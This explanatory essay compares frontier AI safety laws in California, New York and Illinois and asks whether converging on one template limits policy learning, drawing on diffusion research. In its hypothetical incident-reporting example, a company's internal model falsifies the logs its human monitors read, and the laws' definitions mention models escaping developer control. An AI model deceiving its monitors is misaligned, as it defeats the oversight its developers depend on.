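# Does convergence on one frontier AI safety template reduce policy learning?

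## What is the frontier safety template, and what counts as policy learning?

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first one in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same "core regulatory template" in all three. The template requires developers to publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and reduce severe risks from their models), disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents to the state. Supporters think this convergence, the growing similarity of different governments' laws, could become the basis for a national standard. The opposing worry, which predates AI, is that governments that all choose the same rule may never learn whether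 another would have worked better.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urges states to pass frontier safety laws that "mirror one another", arguing that a patchwork would burden companies and regulators. Yet Lehane also wants states to remain "laboratories of democracy" in other areas, such as youth protection, electricity and AI literacy. If states find good policy on children's use of chatbots by experimenting, it is fair to ask why they should not also experiment with rules for the most powerful models, where governments know least. The two positions are compatible only if experiments in frontier safety are less useful or more harmful than those in other areas. That may be true, but OpenAI is one of the companies these laws regulate, so its word alone is not enough to establish it.

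### A year under the template

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later rounds of training that adjust a model's behavior. A developer that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the first training run and 0.3 × 10^26 on later rounds therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

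All three laws target a narrow range of harms. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bad medical advice to one patient and a fall in a company's share price.

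California's law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028, so 2028 is the first year in which one company could be subject to all the duties in all three laws. Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, enters that year with a frontier model on the market and $2 billion in revenue.

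In January Larkfield must have its safety framework on its website. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the measures it takes when a model reaches them, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Companies choose their own methods and standards but must then keep to them, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. Larkfield might promise to withhold any model that gives a novice real help with a nerve agent, and describe how it tests for that. A competitor could choose a different test and a higher threshold. If Larkfield breaks its promise, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and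 Illinois the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Larkfield must also file a statement of who owns it and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

In March the company releases a new model. By the day of release it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Because the company is a large frontier developer, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A smaller frontier developer,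 with revenue of $400 million, would have to publish only the basic facts in its report. It would not need a safety framework, but it would still have to report serious incidents.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, Larkfield also sends state officials a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

Then in August, Larkfield's engineers discover, outside any test, that a model running inside the company has been falsifying the logs that its human monitors read. If the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a "critical safety incident", and Larkfield has 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The report need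 only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and, in California and New York, whether internal use was involved. The definition excludes a good deal. For example, the theft of Larkfield's model weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt.

In October the company rewrites part of its safety framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. California and Illinois also require it to run an anonymous channel through which safety staff can raise concerns. It must hire an outside auditor that year too, because Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires a yearly third-party audit. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer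 has 30 days to publish the auditor's report with suitable redactions. The audit checks compliance, so an auditor could pass a company that followed a weak framework. In an independent evaluation, by contrast, outsiders test the model itself for dangerous capabilities.

All three laws also contain an equivalence clause. If state officials designate a comparable federal standard, Larkfield can satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting that standard.

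### Brandeis and the ice plant

The phrase "laboratories of democracy" goes back to a dispute over ice. In 1925 Oklahoma declared the manufacture and sale of ice a public business and required a license for it. The licensing commission could turn an applicant away if existing plants met local needs. The New State Ice Company, which had a license, sued a man named Liebmann to stop him from selling ice in Oklahoma City without one. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the US Supreme Court majority sided with Liebmann and held the restriction unconstitutional. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, the decision has never been overruled, but later decisions have effectively superseded it.

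Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He was writing in the Great Depression, when many people wanted governments to restrict entry into overcrowded industries. He wrote that "nobody knows" whether this idea was sound, and argued that governments therefore needed the same freedom to experiment that inventors had enjoyed. Trial and error had produced flight, which people had long used as the example of the impossible. He thought it a lucky advantage of federalism that one brave state could, with its citizens' consent, "serve as a laboratory" and run its experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

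Later users of the metaphor have stretched it. The law professors Golden and Levinson, in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, point out that Brandeis never wrote "laboratories of democracy", and that his target was judges who overrode state and federal legislatures. They also doubt his assurance that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country, since a state's policies often affect other states that did not choose them. When Colorado legalized the sale of marijuana, for example, residents of neighboring states could buy it there and carry it home.

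Brandeis's dissent defended only the freedom of states to experiment. The famous passage doesn't address who reads the results or whether other states act on them. The idea that states enact a range of policies and then learn from one another's experience comes from the popular reading of the dissent, which Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) sums up. The laboratory metaphor also doesn't imply that state policies should stay different. Golden and Levinson cite the political scientist G. Alan Tarr, who reasoned that if states really worked like laboratories, a successful experiment in one should lead all the others to adopt the same policy. Identical laws could therefore be the result of learning, but they could also be the result of states copying one another without learning anything.

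### Learning and its look-alikes

In 1929, Arkansas passed an ice law much like Oklahoma's, and Brandeis's footnotes list similar bills in five other states. This is policy diffusion, in which one government's choice affects the choices of others. The spread alone does not show why legislators acted. If those in Arkansas passed the law because they had looked at ice prices and service in Oklahoma and liked what they found, that would be policy learning, the use of evidence about a policy's effects, at home or elsewhere, to adopt, change or repeal it. If they passed it because Oklahoma had one, without regard to how it had turned out, that would be imitation. If they feared that ice companies would take their investment to a state with friendlier rules, that would be competition. If Congress had threatened to withhold road money from any state without an ice law, that would have been coercion.

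In practice the motives mix, even within a single vote, but the definition still helps to sort some cases. A state that studies a neighbor's policy and rejects it has learned, even though it passes no law. And neither New York nor Illinois can have learned much from the effects of California's law before adopting the template. SB 53 had been in force for less than six months when the Illinois legislature sent its bill to the governor on June 26, 2026, and California's first official summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Legislators may well have learned that a bill of this kind could pass without a fight with the industry, which Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest New York's governor had in mind. But that is knowledge about politics, and it doesn't show whether the law makes anyone safer.

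The ice case showed how hard it is to get such knowledge. The company's lawyers argued that service had noticeably improved since 1925, and credited the law. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the ice makers could have made the same improvements without it. Brandeis cited testimony that yearly ice consumption had risen from 712 pounds a person in 1919 to 1,157 in 1929, so the business was growing with or without licenses. Nobody could separate the law's effect from the trend by looking at Oklahoma alone. A comparison with states that had no such law, or a different one, might have helped.

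Learning therefore requires rules that differ between places or change over time in one place. The template reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Illinois has an audit requirement, and reporting deadlines differ. Each developer also writes its own safety framework, so companies under the same law can follow quite different practices.

Variation in policy helps people learn only if they can observe the results. Under the template, frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports are exempt from public-records laws and reach outsiders only as anonymized totals. A deeper problem is that the laws are meant to prevent catastrophes that might never happen even without them, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that any of the laws worked. Judging them sooner will require less direct evidence, such as near misses or whether developers find and fix problems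 before release.

Policy learning also requires someone to make the comparisons. Each state has assigned officials to review incident reports and publish a yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and, under the Senate-passed text, 2029 in Illinois. But Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither California's law nor New York's contains a framework for analyzing the incident and internal-use reports. A capable agency could devise its own method, but a short-staffed one could meet its publishing duty without analyzing the reports.

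The last requirement is the power to revise the law and the willingness to use it. Legislatures can always amend their laws. In New York and Illinois, the yearly reports must also include any changes that officials recommend, and New York's new AI office can add transparency requirements by regulation. California's yearly review is narrower, because the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who is subject to the law but not whether its duties do any good.

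Convergence directly reduces only the variation between rules. How much it reduces learning depends on how well states observe results, compare them and revise their laws. If incident files stay sealed and no one compares them, legislators would learn hardly more from fifty different laws than from one. With good records, competent analysts and a legislature ready to amend, states could learn something even from identical laws, since officials could compare different developers' practices, or the years before and after an amendment. But they could not easily find out how a rule that no state had adopted would have performed.

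## How alike are the frontier safety laws, and how did they become so?

New York and Illinois drew on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) when they wrote their frontier laws. Most of the duties that Larkfield faced in its imaginary year come from that bill, and so does much of the wording. All three statutes list the same ten topics for a safety framework, in the same order. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly identical, including an exception for "lawful activity of the federal government". California's legislators declared that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and New York's legislators repeated the statement in the same words.

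The table below compares the text of the statutes. For New York, it uses the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, which replaced the first version of the RAISE Act. For Illinois, it uses the text that the state Senate passed and that, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the House approved without amendment.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
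| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at New York colleges | Same thresholds |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as New York |
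| Third-party audit | None | None | Yearly, for large frontier developers |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No provisions | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel |
| Main civil penalties (large frontier developers only) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Statement every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
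| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize a federal standard for incident reporting | General, including new reporting and publication duties | No general power |
| City and county rules | Barred | Not addressed | Barred |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Small differences in wording show who copied from whom. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" it. Illinois used California's verb, so its drafters evidently worked from SB 53 for that provision. The registration clause almost certainly came from New York, because California has none. The New York and Illinois versions both penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing the statement, but neither law defines that term,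 though both define a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Two drafters working independently are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Illinois's law therefore combines California's framework and whistleblower sections with New York's deadlines, penalties and registration, and adds an audit duty that the other two states lack.

Even specialists confuse the three laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), wrongly gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline and SB 53 a 2027 start date. Illinois and California both require monthly updates to employees who raise concerns and quarterly reports to directors, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes these requirements as going beyond California's law. The Illinois act delays only its framework and audit duties until 2028, but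 Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers postponed the act itself until then.

Some of the differences are larger than the table suggests. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Suppose Larkfield's engineers have good reason on August 3 to believe that the model falsified its logs in a dangerous way, but don't confirm it until August 13. The company must report to New York and Illinois by August 6. SB 53 leaves open whether discovery means confirmation. If it does, the company has until August 28 to tell California.

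California's whistleblower section is also broader than Illinois's in one respect. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including models below the compute threshold. Illinois requires the danger to come from a frontier model, unless the employee is reporting a violation of the act.

Davis Wright Tremaine sees one core template across the laws, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as an addition to an "emerging patchwork". For frontier safety, "template" is more accurate, because a company that complies with New York's law has already done most of what Illinois requires, with the audit as the main extra expense.

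### From a federal order to a California veto

The threshold of 10^26 operations is older than any of these laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in October 2023 to set which models developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS notes that the threshold remains the reference point for most state bills.

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, combined this threshold with a training cost of at least $100 million. The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model before they began training it. It also placed duties on outside auditors and required companies that supply computing power to check who their customers were.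 Developers had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

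That objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. SB 53 also covers only models above 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for the richest companies. The legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. But SB 53 placed a lighter burden on developers. It dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and its duties for computing suppliers, and mainly required companies to publish what they were doing. Newsom may have come to accept the narrow scope, and he had also stressed adaptability in his veto message, which lighter rules arguably serve. Still, the sequence suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more than his stated reason.

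Between the two bills, Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts published in June 2025. The report favored transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 adopted much of this advice. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it from the final text, so developers need only disclose how far they used one. Legislators also dropped a clause directing the attorney general to propose legislation if smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, came to pose catastrophic risks.

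The final bill, SB 53, was broader than earlier state bills in one respect, since it lowered the threshold for the harms it counted from 100 deaths to 50. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

### New York passes one law and replaces it with another

New York's legislature had already passed a quite different bill, the RAISE Act. When Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, the bill required large developers to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also had a section on employees' rights. Legislators cut both provisions before passing the bill that June, three months before SB 53 became law.

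The remaining text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was still stricter than SB 53. Its central rule barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Under SB 53, Larkfield can release a model that it considers very dangerous if its own framework allows the release and it describes the risk honestly. The New York bill would have made that release illegal. The bill also counted internal use as deployment, except for developing or evaluating the model, so Larkfield could not have avoided the ban by keeping the model for its own staff.

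Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If a thief had copied Larkfield's model weights and the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, the company would have had 72 hours to report it, even if nobody had been hurt. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court to order the company to comply.

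The bill also differed in what it covered. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS links this clause to worries about DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a cheap and capable distilled model in January 2025.

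Governor Kathy Hochul signed this bill on December 19, 2025, after reaching an agreement with legislators to change it. The replacement bill was introduced on January 6, 2026, passed its second chamber on March 11 and was signed by Hochul on March 27, according to Pozza, Scott and White's summary for lawyers. It replaced the whole article with one modeled on SB 53. The stricter version was to take effect 90 days after the December signing, so it may have been in force for about a week in March, which is too short a time to observe its effects.

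Hochul gave no public explanation for the shift toward SB 53, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, but did explain the decision to seek changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The objection is partly convincing, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. It is less convincing about the rest of the bill, whose requirement for repeatable test records was more specific than anything in SB 53.

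The rewrite dropped New York's own rule on deployment but strengthened the law in other ways. It lowered the threshold for harm from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50, and it also covered the risk that a model evades its developer's control. It introduced transparency reports for each new model and regular summaries of the risks of internal use. It also created New York's AI office, which can add disclosure duties. No official in California or Illinois has that power, so New York has the best means of changing its law later.

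### Illinois adds an audit

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of the amendments that turned it into an AI bill on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

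The Illinois legislature had little time to compare regulatory designs in sixteen days, but it did have other models. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have treated developers as compliant if they agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The legislature instead enacted the version closest to California's and New York's laws, with an addition that both states had considered and rejected.

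The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks, disclosure and audits, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Developers must let auditors see unredacted documents, but may require them to read the documents on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Developers may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. State officials receive a redacted copy of the report. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare companies.

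Michigan's HB 4668 is the most distinctive bill elsewhere. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing, from developers that had spent more than $100 million on models in the previous twelve months. It would require audits but, as CSIS reads it, would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, said the bill was not close to passing. Phillips-Robins and Singer count it and a Utah bill among the transparency bills that overlap with SB 53.

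### The ideas that legislators dropped

By the time three states had enacted the template, legislators or governors had discarded several stronger rules:

- SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains this duty.
- SB 1047 also made suppliers of computing power check their customers.
- New York's first version barred the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
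- The same version required test records that outsiders could use to repeat a developer's tests.
- It required reports of stolen weights, failed controls and unauthorized use before anyone was hurt, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.
- Its largest penalties were ten times those in the final law.

No state enforced any of these rules, so nobody could observe their effects. CSIS nevertheless describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" that have tried a variety of approaches, and finds that the most burdensome ones won little support while modest ones became law. This is a fair account of the politics, but a bill's failure shows only that its opponents were strong enough to stop it. Because the governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators did not learn whether a shutdown requirement would have prevented accidents or driven developers out of California.

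If New York had kept its rule on deployment, officials could have seen whether developers delayed releases, wrote more cautious frameworks or declared every risk reasonable. They could also have compared the disputes over the rule with California's experience without such a rule. The comparison would have been imperfect because the same companies operate in both states, but it would have provided evidence about a rule that supporters and opponents can now discuss only in theory.

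Legislators can reject a bad idea without trying it, and the distillation clause is a plausible example. CSIS suggests that New York's legislators probably realized that developers might find other ways to make small but powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. That is a sensible reason to drop the clause, but nobody can tell from the final text which rules were dropped because of good arguments and which because of effective lobbying.

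An idea rejected in one state can also become law in another. SB 1047 and the first draft of RAISE had provisions on auditors, and a version of SB 53 required outside evaluators. None of these provisions became law, but Illinois enacted an audit duty in 2026. It is the only one of the stronger proposals whose results states will soon be able to observe.

### Europe's wider version

The European Union arrived at similar duties by a different route. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out the details. Companies that sign it commit to a safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports, much as in the US states. CSIS describes the jurisdictions as agreeing on how to govern a model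 but not on what to govern.

The European rules cover more models. The strictest European duties begin at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26, and the EU's AI Office can apply them to smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. According to CSIS, the research organization Epoch AI had identified three models above the American threshold as of May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts are rough because Epoch AI often has to estimate training compute that developers don't disclose.

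Europe also recognizes more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Suppose Larkfield's model carries out a cyberattack that permanently disables a water utility's control system. Repairs cost $40 million, and nobody is hurt. Under the Code, this would be a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and Larkfield would have two days to report it. In the three US states, it would probably not have to report the attack, because there are no deaths or injuries and the damage is far below $1 billion. European deadlines for less urgent events are longer than New York's. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for damage to health, rights, property or the environment.

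Outside checks also differ. The Code generally requires outside evaluation of the model itself, but excuses a developer whose model is similar to one already considered safe, or who cannot find qualified experts. The Illinois audit covers only compliance, so the two could reveal different failures in the same company. For example, a developer could pass a European evaluation while neglecting some of its internal procedures.

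### Why the laws converged

Governors explain much of the convergence in California and New York. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the more lenient one. The governor's influence is clearer in New York, where the legislature had already passed its own design. Without Hochul's intervention, the first two frontier laws in the country would have differed in which companies they covered, what they prohibited and how severely they punished violations. Illinois fits this explanation less well. Edly-Allen sponsored all four floor amendments in the Senate, the House did not change the text, and Pritzker signed a bill stricter than the laws it resembled.

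Industry pressure helps explain what the governors wanted. AI companies fought SB 1047, and CSIS reports that outside evaluation met fierce opposition in New York. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that many observers saw the rewriting of RAISE as a concession to the technology industry. Companies also influenced the template before any state adopted it. Leading developers were among the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, and Anthropic later proposed a transparency framework for legislators. A law that requires what the largest companies already do meets less resistance, so several states could settle on it without copying one another.

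Yet companies did not get everything they asked for, and they did not always ask for less regulation. Rewind 93.5 reported that Anthropic and an advocacy group called Secure AI were among those who raised concerns when Illinois took up audits. The amendments that followed clarified who could audit, what an audit should cover and how auditors would protect company secrets, but kept the audit requirement. Industry pressure can account for the removal of strong provisions in New York, but not for three legislatures defining catastrophic risk with the same sentence.

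CSIS puts more weight on what it calls coevolution, in which governments and companies developed their rules together with help from the same small group of people. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the European working group on reducing technical risks. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California report and the transparency part of the European Code. Many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and state lawmakers coordinated their bills. The California bills also shared a sponsor. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047, according to the California State Senate, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists it as a sponsor of SB 53, along with Encode and Secure AI Project.

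CSIS doubts that the American laws came from a "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries through the size of the European market, and notes that Biden's order came first and influenced the European negotiators. Shared experts can explain why governments on both continents chose safety frameworks, but if having the same advisers were enough to make laws the same, the European and American rules would match much more closely than they do. Direct copying better explains the finer similarities among the states' laws.

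Federal pressure may have encouraged the copying. In December 2025 the Trump administration ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with onerous ones. A leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not. Supporters of federal preemption had warned of a flood of conflicting state rules, and a New York law that matched California's weakened that argument. Hochul signed RAISE in the same month as the order, which is consistent with federal influence, but there is no direct evidence that federal pressure affected the terms of the bargain.

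Lock-in, in which an early choice becomes hard to abandon because others have built on it, whether or not it was the best choice, may also have played a part. A company that has trained its staff to follow SB 53 has reason to oppose a different system in the next state, and a legislator there can save time by borrowing a text that another governor has already signed. Lock-in is consistent with the survival of the 10^26 threshold after Trump revoked the order that introduced it, and with a clause in SB 53 that directs state officials to follow any federal definition of these models and developers, as far as the law's purposes allow.

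But these laws are too new to show that states can't depart from the template. Illinois added audits less than ten months after California enacted SB 53, so legislators can at least expand the shared text. Changing a part that all three states have in common may be harder. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027. If it proposes a new threshold and the legislature agrees, New York and Illinois will have to decide whether to adopt it or keep the old one.

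## Do states learn from each other's policies or only copy them?

If California changes its compute threshold in 2027, officials in New York and Illinois might study how the old one performed before deciding whether to follow, or they might copy the change without checking. Political scientists have studied such choices since the 1960s, mostly for policies such as lotteries, smoking restrictions and health insurance. They have good evidence that policies spread from one government to another, but much less that governments pay attention to how well the policies worked.

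### Who adopts first

The political scientist Jack Walker published an influential comparison of the states in 1969. The archive of his data, *Diffusion of Public Policy Innovation Among the American States* (1992), gives the year in which each of 48 states began each of 85 programs. Walker scored states on each program by how early they adopted it. If a program took 20 years to spread from the first state to the last, a state that adopted it after five years scored 0.25. States with low average scores were the pioneers.

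DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s and found no evidence that populous or rich states were likelier to adopt policies first, though more urban ones were. California introduced the most policies, but Connecticut was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. These results undercut early studies, which found that the pioneering states were larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan, as Shipan and Volden (2008) recall in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*.

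This kind of ranking measures how quickly states adopt new policies. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Which States Are Most Innovative* (2012) reports the complaint that states get credit for adopting a new idea early whether or not the idea is good. California's place at the top is therefore not evidence that SB 53 is well designed.

In 1990 Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry changed the method with a study of state lotteries. They looked at each state in each year until it adopted a lottery, and asked what made adoption more likely that year. Their model included conditions inside the state, such as its finances, and the number of neighbors that already had a lottery, and they found that both mattered. The approach became so common that Mallinson (2021) searched for "policy diffusion" together with "berry and berry" to find studies for *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?*, a review of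 work published from 1990 to 2018.

The abstract of the published review *Growth and gaps* lists adoptions by neighbors, ideological distance between states and the professionalism of legislatures among the commonly used variables. None of the three measures whether the policy worked. They can help predict which state will adopt next, but a neighbor's influence has several possible explanations. For example, a state without a lottery might have studied the one next door and liked the results, or it might have noticed its own residents driving across the border to buy tickets.

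### Smoking laws in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tried to separate these explanations. They followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or made it harder for young people to get cigarettes. They used a different measure for each explanation. The table gives the results of testing each explanation separately. The odds are the chance that a city adopts a restriction in a given year divided by the chance that it doesn't.

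| Explanation | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in the odds of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities that already had the restriction | 49% higher for each additional ten percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the restriction, relative to the city's own population | 33% lower for an increase of one standard deviation |
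| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had the restriction | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, and whether state law barred local rules | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower if the state barred local rules |

The measure of competition is based on the assumption that smokers will travel a few miles for dinner. If neither a small town nor a neighboring city five times its size has a restaurant restriction, the town scores 5.0 and the city scores 0.2, because the town has more customers to lose. The measure of imitation uses the nearest larger city, such as San Francisco for Oakland, on the assumption that local politicians want their own city to resemble it.

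These measures overlap. For instance, San Francisco's law counts toward both learning and imitation in Oakland. Shipan and Volden therefore put all the measures into one model, and the effect of a larger neighbor's law shrank the most. It raised a city's odds of adopting one by about 58 percent instead of tripling them. Much of what had looked like imitation was correlated with adoption across the state.

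Shipan and Volden also tested how long the effects lasted. A city that copies a neighbor for appearances should do so quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence about a law's effects should stay useful for years. When they used adoptions from two years earlier, the coefficient for imitation fell by almost half and the one for learning fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities, which tend to have more professional governments, also learned more and imitated less by these measures.

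The design is clever, but its measure of learning includes no data on the laws' effects, such as smoking rates or restaurant revenue. Shipan and Volden acknowledge this and call what they measured the "opportunity to learn". A shift in opinion across a state could lead many councils to act at about the same time without studying each other, and the data would look much the same.

They defend the measure by arguing that cities rarely repealed these laws and health researchers found them effective, so a council that followed the majority was following a success. That is reasonable for smoking laws, but they add that limited evidence of success would make it harder to tell what cities had learned. Frontier AI laws have this problem. If twenty states enacted the template next year, the same measure would show a large opportunity to learn, although no state would yet have good evidence of the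 template's effects. A legislator in the twenty-first state might take the twenty adoptions as a sign that the template works, even though those states had made the same assumption about one another.

Adoption can also speed up for reasons unrelated to evidence. When North Carolina barred new local smoking rules, it gave localities three months to pass their own first. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before, a jump that three months of new research can't explain. The prospect of federal preemption could produce a similar rush of state AI laws, which would look like rapid diffusion on a chart.

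### Children's health insurance

The best evidence of learning comes from a policy whose results officials could count. In 1997 Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program, which gives states federal money to insure children from families with modest incomes and lets them design much of the program. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) studies the changes that states made to their programs from 1998 to 2001. It pairs each state, as a possible follower, with every other state, as a possible leader, which makes 2,450 pairs. For each pair and year, it tests whether the follower's policy moved toward the leader's.

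Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. They also copied states with similar politics, populations and budgets, rather than simply copying their neighbors. This is close to the popular reading of Brandeis, in which states adopt what works elsewhere and avoid what fails.

Evidence of success mattered more, however, for changes that lowered a program's cost than for changes that raised it, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. The result for agencies is surprising, since one would expect their specialists to be more likely than legislators to read the evaluations. If the pattern for costs carried over to frontier AI, evidence that states could safely drop a duty would spread more easily than evidence that they should add one.

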